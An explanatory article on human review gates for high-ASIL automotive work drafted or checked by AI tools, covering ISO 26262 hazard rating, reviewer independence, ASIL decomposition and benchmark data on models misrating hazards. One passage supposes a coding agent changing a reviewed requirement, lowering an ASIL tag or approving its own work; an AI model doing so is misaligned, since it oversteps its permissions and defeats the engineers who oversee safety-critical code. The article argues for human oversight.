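# Human review gates for high-ASIL items in AI-assisted automotive engineering

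## Safety integrity levels, engineering review and AI tools

A human review gate is a step in an engineering workflow that work can pass only with the recorded approval of an authorised person. In the car industry, these gates apply to systems whose failure could kill someone, such as the brakes, steering or drive motor control. Engineers now use AI models to draft and check much of the work on these systems, from the first list of hazards to the test reports, and the models sometimes produce fluent documents with serious mistakes. The gate leaves the decision to accept such work to a qualified person.

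The rules for this work come largely from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means "the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, a definition repeated in a companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in fog. A brake controller that freezes falls under ISO 26262.

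ISO 26262 grades the rigour that a safety requirement needs by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. A class below A, called QM (quality management), covers cases where a company's ordinary quality process is enough.

### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Engineers assign the level in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), usually before a detailed design exists. They pair a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Severity (S) is the harm people could suffer. Exposure (E) is how often a vehicle is in that situation. Newcomers often mistake it for the probability of the fault. Controllability (C) is the chance that the driver or someone nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The wording of the classes below comes from Sphinx-Needs' *HARA*, a demonstration analysis for a requirements-management tool.

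| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
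| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

Once the engineers agree on the three ratings, they read the ASIL from a fixed grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* prints in full. An event rated 0 on any scale is not assigned an ASIL. For all other events (S1 to S3, E1 to E4, C1 to C3), adding the three numbers gives exactly the same result as the grid: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

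Of the 36 possible combinations, one gives ASIL D, three give ASIL C, and half give QM. "High ASIL" here means C and D. The standard does not use this term, and each company decides where its stricter treatment begins.

A small error in a rating matters because every step on a scale moves the result by one level. The Sphinx-Needs demonstration assigns ASIL D to S3 and E4 with a controllability of either C2 or C3, but with C2 the sum is 9 and the correct level is C. This error makes the level too strict. A one-level error in the other direction, from C to B, would take a requirement out of the high-ASIL group.

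For example, an electric car's motor controller might command drive torque that the driver has not requested, on a street where people are crossing. The car may strike and kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4, assuming that driving among pedestrians takes up more than a tenth of the car's operating time, the usual threshold for that rating. Controllability is C3 because the pedestrian is only a few metres ahead and most drivers would brake too late. The ratings add up to 10 (3 + 4 + 3), so the hazard is assigned ASIL D.

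All three ratings are open to argument. An analyst who pictures a car park, walking pace and a driver with a foot already over the brake might choose S2 and C2, which gives a sum of 8 and ASIL B. When situations give different levels, the hazard takes the highest. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 cases of unintended drive force or torque from industrial projects, and the highest level among them is ASIL C. The ASIL D in the worked case therefore depends on its particular ratings, not on the malfunction alone.

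The ratings rest on expert judgement, and the SAFARI material gives some idea of how consistent that judgement is. Certified functional-safety engineers produced the original analyses in workshops, and colleagues then reviewed them. For the benchmark, two engineers independently rechecked each case. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Because they were checking existing answers, two teams rating the hazards from scratch would probably agree less often. For vehicle motion control, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) provides a common method and example results, which should make ratings more consistent. AI models are much worse at assigning these ratings than at describing the hazard.

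### From hazard to release

The engineers first turn the torque hazard into a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole vehicle. In this case, the car must not deliver drive torque well above the driver's request for longer than a set time. The time limit depends on how quickly the fault could lead to harm. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL D rating. Reviewers of the HARA look for driving situations that the team missed and ratings that it cannot justify.

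The next step is to write requirements that an engineer can build against. For example, one might require a monitoring function to compare the torque command with the accelerator pedal position and switch the motor off when the two disagree. This requirement normally also carries ASIL D. A reviewer checks whether it and the related requirements together achieve the safety goal, and whether it can be tested.

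A programmer then writes the monitoring function. The code must be traceable to its requirement, because a reviewer can only judge it against a stated obligation. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes how AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier, does this. Comments in the code cite requirement numbers, and a separate database holds the full text. The paper's example is a function tagged "ASIL-D" that has to check, among other things, that engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 rpm. Before the programmer can commit a change, colleagues review it, and software checks it against coding rules such as MISRA, a widely used set for safety-critical C and C++.

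Testers feed the monitoring function a false pedal signal and measure how long it takes to cut the torque. Reviewers check whether the tests cover the requirement and whether the results come from the version that will ship. Before release, the team assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Independent assessors then examine it.

In ISO 26262, a work product is any document, model, code file or test result that the process requires. Most of the checks described so far are verification reviews, in which someone checks whether a work product is technically correct, complete and consistent. For certain key work products, the standard also requires a confirmation review, in which a person with a prescribed degree of independence from the author checks that the work product meets the standard.

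Few items make this journey only once. If the motor supplier changes a sensor, the requirement may change, and then the code, the tests and part of the safety case go round again. Much of the appeal of AI tools lies in these repeat trips. (ISO 26262 reserves the word "item" for the vehicle system under analysis. In connection with a review gate it means whatever someone submits for approval, be it a hazard rating or a code change.)

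### What AI tools do at each step

By late 2026, AI tools or research prototypes exist for every stage of this path. For hazard analysis, The Embassy of Good Science's *A case study on safety engineers using AI tools* describes software under development at NIT. The software lists possible control actions and failure modes for a driver-assistance system and flags gaps in an analysis that engineers have begun. The case study recommends that engineers write down why they accept, modify or reject each suggestion, and that they run some analyses by hand in parallel to check the tool. According to the case study, there is pressure to develop such products because carmakers release software updates often and safety approval delays them.

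AI4SDV, a European research project with more than 50 partners, is the largest of these projects. Its planned tools generate code and tests, look for errors in system architectures, work out what a change affects, and link safety cases across documents. According to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), the partners expect AI to support up to 80 percent of engineering tasks in the long term. They also want more than 30 percent fewer errors in first complete versions. The project has yet to show that it can meet these goals. Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE, a project partner, sees little point in much faster development if the safety case is finished months later. The institute is also working on how engineers can review and correct what the AI produces.

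For code, the AUMOVIO assistant is the best-documented case, because nine developers tried it on live projects for two weeks. It has three functions. "Generate" writes the body of a function from its specification, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules. "Verify" was the most-used function, with four mentions against three for each of the others, but that difference means very little with only nine people. The developers also ran "verify" on code they had written themselves, which is more informative than the count. Only one of the nine said the assistant's output always conformed to the rules.

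Companies also sell AI tools for testing and debugging. In October, TASKING (2026), which makes tools for embedded software, announced an AI kit for debugging analysis that works with the developer's choice of language model or agent. In its marketing, the company claims that the kit simplifies safety certification.

### Tools that comment and tools that write

For a review gate, whether a tool can change the project's records matters more than which step it serves. NIT's software and AUMOVIO's "verify" return comments and leave the requirement or code unchanged. An engineer reads the comments and decides what to do. Such a tool can still do harm, because an engineer who sees no warnings may look less carefully.

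Among the tools that write, "generate" and "edit" work at a developer's request, inside the developer's editor. *Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026) lists coding agents that go further by planning their own steps, editing files, running tests and submitting the result for merging into the shared code. A tool with that much access could change a requirement after a reviewer has read it, or lower the ASIL tag that determines how strictly everyone treats the code. If its account has permission, it could even mark its own work as approved.

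*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a research workflow from the Technical University of Munich in which a language model helps check code and may also correct it. The workflow starts with code for an emergency-braking function. The model extracts the signals that the code uses, and a conventional program checks that they exist in the vehicle's catalogue. The model then describes the code as a chain of events, and another program compares their order with safety rules. In one test scenario, the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, which breaks the rule that acceleration may come only before detection. If a check fails, either the user repairs the code or the model receives the findings and an instruction to correct it. Code that passes goes on to a simulator or a control unit on a test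 bench.

The rule check in this design runs on the model's description of the code. If the model leaves the acceleration command out of its description, the code can pass the check with the fault still in it. Petrovic and colleagues also allow a language model to help write the rules. One model could then supply the corrected code, the description of it and the rules for checking it. Someone independent of that process would have to read the code before it went into a production vehicle.

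### The review gate and the meaning of "override"

The review gate comes before a requirement enters the approved set, a code change enters the shared code, or a test report enters the safety case. The workflow software holds each ASIL C or D item at the gate until an authorised person approves it, then records who approved it, in what role, when, and the exact version approved.

At the gate, the human verdict "overrides" the automated one only in a narrow sense. A high-ASIL item that passes every automated check still needs human approval for release, and a human rejection stands regardless of the automated results. The author can revise and resubmit the item, but the revision is a new version and needs a new review. Neither rule authorizes a reviewer to approve an item that has failed an automated check, so a company has to settle that case separately.

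The AUMOVIO study illustrates why passing automated checks should not be enough. Zinovyeva and colleagues ran automated rule checks on AI-generated versions of 574 C functions and on the versions AUMOVIO's engineers had written for production. The best model averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function, and the engineers averaged 2.45. These counts are not a reliable measure of which code is better, because the checks only search for patterns in the text. The models had put defensive tests throughout the code, such as repeated checks that a pointer is valid. The engineers had often left such tests out because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition, which a pattern search cannot detect. The study did not check whether the generated functions compiled or met their requirements. Zinovyeva and colleagues want qualified engineers to review everything the AI assistant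 produces, and they list human approval gates among the safeguards.

"Override" also has an older meaning in cars, and the torque example makes it easy to confuse the two. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposal from the US road-safety regulator, would require that pressing the brake pedal can override the accelerator pedal. That kind of override operates while the car is moving, whereas a review gate applies to documents, code and test results during development. The software for a brake-throttle override would itself have to pass the gate before any customer drove a car that contained it.

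## What ISO 26262 requires people to review

ISO 26262 requires people to check certain work products and grades how independent those people must be from whoever produced them. It leaves each company to fit the checks into its workflow and has no rule that work must stop at a review gate. For the electric car's motor controller, which has an ASIL D torque hazard, the standard makes some human reviews compulsory whether an engineer or an AI model drafted the document, and the company chooses to add others.

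### The three confirmation measures

Part 2 of the standard, on safety management, calls its independent checks "confirmation measures". A confirmation review examines one work product, a functional safety audit examines the process, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the vehicle system achieves functional safety. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electric parking brakes, explains how the three relate.

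According to 42HOW, confirmation reviews and audits check whether engineers developed the safety measures in the prescribed way, and the assessment evaluates the merit of the measures. In practice, checking the process and judging the merit overlap. The 2018 edition expects a confirmation reviewer to look at correctness, completeness, consistency and adequacy, and judging whether a HARA is correct requires thinking about how a car behaves in situations such as a street full of pedestrians.

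An auditor compares what the project did with its safety plan, which lists the safety activities and who is responsible for them. The auditor also checks the plan's work products against the company's own rules, looks for any that are missing, and examines the team's reasons for leaving out or adapting an activity.

The assessment is the broadest of these checks. The assessor uses the results of the reviews and audits, examines whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. As 42HOW explains, the team should plan the assessment by the start of system-level development, carry it out in stages and finish it before release for production. On a simple project, the company can combine the reviews and the audit with the assessment.

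In the foreword to Part 2, ISO (2018) lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the main changes from the 2011 edition. An auditor can consider an argument that an unusual way of working still achieves the aim of a clause. This leaves some room for companies whose engineers now draft with AI tools, if they can make that argument.

### How independent the reviewer must be

The standard defines four independence levels. The definition of the strictest one mentions release authority, the power to decide that the product can go into production.

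| Level | Status of the check | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended | Anyone other than the author |
| I1 | Required | Anyone other than the author |
| I2 | Required | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Required | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority |

Part 2 then assigns a level of independence to each confirmation measure, normally based on the highest ASIL among the system's safety goals. A controller with one ASIL D goal and five ASIL A goals therefore needs an I3 review of its safety plan.

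| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the impact analysis for the vehicle system | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the HARA | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety plan | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the functional safety concept | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the technical safety concept | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety analyses | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
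| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Review of the safety validation specification | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The impact analysis establishes whether the system is new or modified and, if modified, what the changes affect. The functional safety concept describes how the system will meet its safety goals, and the technical safety concept turns that into requirements on components. The safety analyses look for faults that could defeat the design, including single causes that disable two protections at once. Anyone configuring a gate should take the levels from a licensed copy of the 2018 text, because summaries of the 2011 edition still circulate and its table is different.

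The requirements change most between ASIL B and ASIL C. At B, a colleague from the same team can review the motor controller's safety concept, and the audit and assessment are only recommended. At C, the audit and assessment are compulsory, and the reviewer must report to a different direct superior than the team does. A company that treats C and above as "high ASIL" is therefore following a distinction already in the standard.

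ASIL D requires a reviewer from a different department, while ASIL C requires only one from a different team. The manager who has to ship the motor controller on time should have no say over the reviewer's budget or career. A small supplier with a single engineering department may have nobody who qualifies and would then have to bring in an outsider. The reviews of the integration and test strategy and of the safety validation specification stay at I2 for ASIL D, so a reviewer from a different team is enough.

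Only the HARA and the impact analysis need I3 at every ASIL, and the HARA needs it even if every hazard is rated QM. The HARA produces the ASIL, so if its review depended on the result, a team that underrated a hazard would also weaken the review that might catch the mistake. If an AI tool rated the torque hazard B instead of D, most of the later reviews would move from another department to the author's own team. An impact analysis can do similar damage by wrongly treating a new design as a minor change.

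Someone independent enough of the project to satisfy I3 may know little about motor control. Part 2 covers competence in a separate clause, and the company has to find someone who meets both requirements.

### Verification and change management

The table does not list source code or test reports. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, names the confirmation reviews that matter for software: those of the software parts of the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case. The function that cuts the motor's torque therefore needs verification, but the standard does not require an I3 reviewer to read it, even at ASIL D.

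Part 8, on supporting processes, sets the general rules for verification. The team has to plan it, specify it, carry it out and evaluate the result. The plan covers the methods, the pass and fail criteria, and what to do if something unexpected turns up. The record identifies the work product, gives a clear pass or fail, and explains any skipped steps. Review is one verification method, along with analysis, simulation and testing, and the I0 to I3 scale does not apply to it.

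For code, Part 6 lists suitable methods by ASIL. Inspection, in which colleagues read the code following a formal procedure, is "highly recommended" from ASIL B to D. Static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it, is highly recommended at every ASIL. A high recommendation is weaker than a requirement. Under the general rules in Part 8 (ISO, 2018), the listed methods contribute to confidence that the team has met the underlying requirement, and the team can replace a method if it gives a rationale. A company could try to argue that a set of automated analyses makes human inspection of ASIL D code unnecessary, but it would have to persuade its assessor.

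Part 8 has stricter requirements for changes. Someone has to submit a request, the team has to analyse its effect on safety and on other work products, and authorised persons have to accept, reject or delay it. Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* applies this process to an open-source automotive software project, where a change request is the only way to add a feature or alter the scope of an existing one. The authorised persons include the project lead and the managers for safety, security and quality. An earlier version of the process named a technical lead and a module lead in place of the project lead. The standard requires named people to decide, but the project can choose their job titles.

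Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Workflows*, the safety manager also ensures that each request receives an impact analysis. Before a release, the safety manager verifies that its preconditions are met and that the release notes are correct, complete and consistent. An AI tool could draft the request and the impact analysis in such a process, but a person would still make the decision.

Descriptions of change management differ on when that decision is made. Eclipse S-CORE's authorised persons decide before anyone implements the change. SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site, places the choice to accept, reject or delay the change after implementation, verification and validation. These are separate decisions, one to permit the work and one to approve its result, and a high-ASIL change should have both. Eclipse S-CORE's project lead makes the later decision, approving the closing of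 a request after verification has shown that the change works. A review gate is also for approving results. If a company relies only on the early permission, an AI agent could get approval for a sensible plan and then carry it out badly.

### What companies add

A review gate for high-ASIL items goes beyond these duties. The company may require a signature on every ASIL C or D code change, and it may want the signer to come from another team, although the standard requires that separation only for confirmation measures. The company also sets its own rule that a human rejection stands even when every automated check has passed.

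Confirmation reviews can begin as soon as a document is ready, and 42HOW gives the start of series production as the deadline for finishing them. In principle, engineers could build on an unreviewed safety concept for months. A gate also requires the review to be finished by the time the document enters the approved set. This adds time to each item, but a mistake found then has had less chance to spread into the requirements, code and tests.

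The company may set these extra rules, but once they are in the safety plan it must follow them, because an auditor will compare the engineers' work with the plan. Suppose the company promises in the plan that someone outside the team will approve every ASIL D code change, and the records show that the author's teammate approved forty of them. The auditor can report that as a failure to follow the plan, even though the standard doesn't require an outside reviewer for code. It is therefore safer for the company to include only rules that its engineers will follow.

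A project could have a signature on every code change and still not satisfy the standard because it lacks the I3 confirmation review of its HARA. The signatures would count towards verification, but they would not replace that review.

### Whether software can be the reviewer

ISO published the current edition in 2018, before language models could draft a hazard analysis, and its confirmation measures neither provide for software as a reviewer nor expressly forbid it. The definitions of the independence levels refer throughout to a person. I2 depends on who that person's direct superior is, and I3 depends on management, resources and release authority. An AI model has no direct superior, so it is hard to see how it could hold any of these levels.

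A company might reply that the standard uses "person" only because nobody had any other reviewer in mind in 2018. Independence is meant to provide a fresh judgement, free of project pressure, and deadlines and promotions do not affect a model. This argument has some force, but the people who run the model do have deadlines. If the motor team chooses the model, writes its instructions and can run it again until it passes the document, the team controls the verdict. Moving the model to another department would reduce that problem, but would not help if the drafting and checking models make the same mistakes. Someone would also still have to answer for the decision.

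ISO's compliance rules in Part 8 let a company depart from a requirement if it shows through tailoring that the requirement does not apply, or gives a rationale that the non-compliance is acceptable. That rationale must then be evaluated under Part 2. A company that wanted to use an AI model as its confirmation reviewer would therefore need people to judge whether that was acceptable, which removes much of the saving.

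Certification bodies do not appear to have published a common position on this question. The standard is best read as allowing an AI tool to prepare material for a confirmation review, while a suitably independent person reaches the verdict. The tool might compare the HARA with a checklist, or list driving situations that the team left out. If the reviewer relies on its output, the standard's rules on tool confidence apply. A company that reads the standard more permissively should agree on that interpretation with its assessor before the project begins, because a disagreement just before release could force it to repeat years of reviews.

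### The third edition and the AI specification

The 2018 edition is still the latest published, but its replacement is moving faster than expected. In July 2026, *Automotive Standards Update*, from the training and consulting company Omnex, expected the draft international standard in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, about a year ahead of that timetable. Comments on a working draft of the same part had closed only in March. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that a draft of Part 2, which contains the confirmation measures, is also planned.

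Omnex allowed roughly half a year between the draft international standard and publication. With the same interval, the third edition would come out in 2027, though comments could easily delay it. Part 6, on software, had already received about 300 comments at an earlier stage.

Little so far suggests that the new edition will settle the question of AI reviewers. The scope of the draft Part 8 lists the same twelve subjects as the 2018 edition, including verification, change management and confidence in software tools, but not AI. New rules could still appear under those headings. Omnex's list of gaps for the committees to address includes machine learning validation, but its examples, training data and neural network drift, concern AI inside the car.

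The draft exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so many engineers will still follow the 2018 independence levels for years.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification on AI and functional safety, deals more directly with engineering tools. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", and engineers are meant to use it together with the applicable functional safety standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report that preceded the specification, mentions only design and development in its scope. Adding "verify" brings in AI tools that check work done by people or other models.

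It is uncertain how much the specification will help someone designing a review gate. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the specification's purpose mainly in terms of AI built into safety functions, so engineering tools may get only brief treatment. The joint working group does have relevant expertise, since it combines ISO and IEC's AI committee with IEC's functional safety committee. ISO/IEC (2026) closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, so companies cannot yet treat its contents as settled.

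### Legal force

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but ZVEI notes that most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so a supplier that skips a required confirmation review may be in breach of contract. The supplier also needs documents that show what it did, because verbal assurances are not enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It does not normally apply to a tool that drafts or checks engineering documents, because such a tool is not a safety component of the car and the Act does not list its use as high-risk. Even for AI inside the car, the Act leaves detailed requirements to EU vehicle-approval law.

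China has gone further in giving functional-safety documents legal weight. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) reports that three mandatory national standards, covering automatic emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving, now require a review of these documents before a vehicle can enter the market. Each standard refers to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262. The documentation requirements in GB/T 34590 had previously been recommendations and industry custom. The document review is now compulsory alongside track and road tests, partly because a driving test cannot reproduce every fault inside a chip.

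The Chinese rules also affect suppliers that never deal with the regulator. 董 describes disputes in which a chipmaker declares its product suitable up to ASIL C and a customer puts it in an ASIL D controller. The customer may be able to make this safe by adding protections elsewhere, but must then supply evidence for them. Chipmakers, suppliers and carmakers are advised to write into their development agreements who delivers and who confirms each document, since a gap at any one company can hold up approval of the whole car.

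## How the gate decides which items need a human signature

The workflow software identifies ASIL C and D items by their label, usually a field in the requirements database or a tag in the code. If the motor controller's torque monitor is labeled B instead of D, a change to it goes straight into the shared code without reviewers knowing about it, so they have no chance to catch any mistakes.

### How a label travels from hazard to code

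The HARA sets the ASIL, and everything below it inherits that level. Under Part 3 of the standard (ISO, 2018), each safety goal takes the ASIL of its hazard. When a team merges similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest level among them. The team then derives at least one functional safety requirement from each goal. These requirements inherit the goal's level, as do the more detailed hardware and software requirements and the code that implements them.

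Items inherit their level through trace links, the recorded references from one work product to another. A comment in the torque monitor's code cites a requirement number, the requirement's database entry points to a parent requirement, and the chain ends at the safety goal. Some tools copy the level down this chain. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the documentation for the safety-analysis program medini, describes levels passing from the HARA to goals, requirements and elements of the design model. Automatic copying prevents typing errors, but if a rating is wrong, every item below it gets the wrong rating too.

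The chain often branches. The function that reads the accelerator pedal may serve both the ASIL D torque goal and an ASIL A cruise control goal, in which case it must meet ASIL D. Sharing hardware can also raise a level. Suppose a QM logging routine runs on the same processor as the torque monitor and could overwrite its memory. ISO requires engineers to develop both to ASIL D unless they can argue that the routine will not disturb the monitor ("freedom from interference" in the standard).

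### Decomposition and the level in brackets

Engineers can also legitimately lower a level as it is passed down through the design, using ASIL decomposition. They replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would meet the original by itself, and assign them to sufficiently independent parts of the design. Both parts would have to fail before the car violated the safety goal, so each can carry a lower level. Part 9 of the standard has listed the permitted splits since the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), and the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), keeps decomposition in the same clause.

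| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two halves of each split add up to the original level. The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal, and it stays the same no matter how many times engineers split the requirement. The Serbian standards institute ISS says a new edition of Part 9 is at the working-draft stage, so the details may change.

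For the torque goal, the team might give B(D) to both the torque monitor and the function that calculates the torque command. It could instead give QM(D) to the function and D(D) to the monitor. ISO advises putting the higher level on the safety mechanism, which is generally smaller and simpler than the main function.

A gate that checked only the letter before the bracket would hold neither of the B(D) requirements. Repeated splits make this worse. D can be split into C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) can then be split into B(D) and A(D). The ASIL D goal then depends on three requirements at B, A and A, and this gate would not require a signature for any of them. A gate that checks the letter in brackets holds all three.

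The bracket rule is stricter than the standard, which tells engineers to develop each part to its decomposed level. Engineers may still use ASIL B methods for a B(D) requirement, but the rule adds a signature because the lower level depends on an argument that the parts are independent, and later changes can undo that argument. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) restates the condition that without sufficient independence, both requirements go back to the initial ASIL. If a programmer rewrites the monitor to take its pedal signal from the same software routine as the torque calculation, one fault can defeat both. Each B(D) should then have been a D, but someone has to read the change to notice this.

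AI tools can also compromise independence. ISO warns that duplicating software is generally not enough to justify a lower level, because the copies share the same faults. If one language model writes both the torque calculation and the monitor, both programs may contain the same misreading of the requirement, even if their code looks different. This problem is newer than the standard, but it belongs in the team's analysis of dependent failures, which looks for single causes that disable both parts.

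Engineers were misapplying decomposition well before AI tools arrived. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some companies did not apply the method fully as intended. Practice may have improved since then. Engineers also need the original level for other work, such as integration. In an example from FS Micro's functional-safety blog (*Article #56*), a control unit's signal-routing requirements carry QM(B), but the team still has to integrate the parts to ASIL B.

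Software can partly check how an ASIL is split between two requirements. No Magic's *Cameo Safety and Reliability Analyzer 2024x Documentation* describes a rule that reports an error when the standard does not allow the split. The rule checks the arithmetic, but engineers still have to show that the parts are independent. According to No Magic, the program also fills in the second half of a split automatically. An engineer who selects C(D) for one requirement therefore also sets A(D) on the other, perhaps without looking at it.

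A project can avoid most of these complications by sorting changes by file location. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project, plans no decomposition and develops all its safety-related software to ASIL B, its highest level, according to its *Platform Safety Plan*. Each area of the repository has designated owners who must approve any change to its files, and the owners of safety-related areas need a year of relevant professional practice. This works well when one level covers everything. A project building a motor controller with goals from QM to ASIL D would have to either send every change to its most qualified reviewers or sort changes by level.

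### How well AI models assign the level

This inheritance assumes that the top-level rating is correct. Wu and colleagues built the SAFARI benchmark to test whether language models can supply that rating. Its 3,000 industrial cases all concern unintended drive force or torque, the same malfunction as in the motor controller example. Each case describes a situation in eleven fields, including the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, speeds and the position of other road users. The model must describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability.

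The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They used a few-shot prompt, which included three solved cases as examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which included the same examples and an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

The quality of the written descriptions varied. Another language model graded them from 0 to 1, and its grades correlated closely with those of certified engineers. With few-shot prompts, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for describing the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.20, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models generally describe hazardous events well. In one error that Wu and colleagues analyse, the model wrote that the car hits the vehicle ahead on a straight urban road, while the engineers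 described the car going downhill with a gap of 33 metres. Slope and distance both affect whether a driver can stop in time.

The main measure for the ratings is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score combines precision, the share of cases given the label that deserve it, with recall, the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so F1 is low if either figure is low.

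Suppose 70 of 100 hazards are QM and there are 10 each of ASIL A, B and C. A model that labels everything QM is 70% accurate, but a gate that relied on its labels would send nothing to a reviewer. The model's macro-F1 is only 0.21, because its F1 is 0.82 for QM (precision 0.7, recall 1) and zero for the other three labels.

In SAFARI, GPT-5.5 with few-shot prompts had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and got 41.5% of the levels right. Qwen3.5-122B with chain-of-thought prompts had the highest accuracy, 53.3%, but a slightly lower macro-F1 of 0.247. Wu and colleagues also wrote a program with a few fixed rules, such as giving S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Its macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and it beat 13 of them on controllability.

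The most damaging error for a gate is a QM label on a hazard that should have an ASIL. Pooled across the nine models, this error occurred in 14.9% of ASIL A to C cases with few-shot prompts and 41.0% with chain-of-thought prompts. For ASIL C alone, the rates were 10.8% and 39.2%.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) surprisingly made the results worse. Accuracy rose for at least six of the nine models, but macro-F1 rose for only two. This pattern would appear if the models chose QM more often, because QM is over-represented in the data. A company that compared prompts by accuracy alone could easily choose one that leads the models to miss more high-ASIL items.

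SAFARI covers a single malfunction, and its data stop at ASIL C, so it has no direct evidence on how often models underrate an ASIL D hazard. The models worked from short structured descriptions without the company's own records, and Wu and colleagues used the 1,600 training cases only as a source of examples. A specially trained tool might do better, and models released since the test could have much lower error rates. The figures are best treated as a reason to measure a tool's error rate before trusting its labels.

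### What the errors would do to a gate

Suppose a project has 200 items that belong at ASIL C and the gate relies entirely on AI labels. About 22 items (200 × 0.108) would pass without a signature at the few-shot rate, and about 78 (200 × 0.392) at the chain-of-thought rate.

These figures could be too low because they count only drops to QM, and an ASIL C item labeled A or B would also miss the gate. They could also be too high, since a safety goal often covers several situations and takes the highest level among them, so a model that underrates one situation may still get the goal right.

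The errors would also cluster, because items inherit their levels from goals. If the 200 items were split evenly among five goals, and the model rated each goal once with independent errors, the average loss at the few-shot rate would still be about 22 items. But the project would have a 56% chance of losing none and a 44% chance of losing at least 40 together. At the chain-of-thought rate, the chance of losing all the items under at least one goal would be 92%.

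Controllability needs the most attention because Wu and colleagues identify it as the main source of wrong levels. The torque hazard starts at ASIL D, with ratings of S3, E4 and C3. Lowering controllability to C2 gives ASIL C, which still requires a human signature, but lowering it to C1 gives ASIL B, which doesn't. An item that is already ASIL C loses the signature requirement if its severity, exposure or controllability is rated just one step too low.

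The controllability classes are based on estimates of how people react. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. With S3 and E4, the gate would hold the item if 98 drivers in 100 could avoid the pedestrian and release it if 99 could, but few teams can estimate that number so precisely.

Models also err in the safe direction. In another SAFARI case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at a junction while someone crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1 because the driver has room to stop, and arrived at ASIL B. The model chose C3, which raised the rating to ASIL D. That error would create a lot of unnecessary work for the team, though it would not hide anything from a reviewer.

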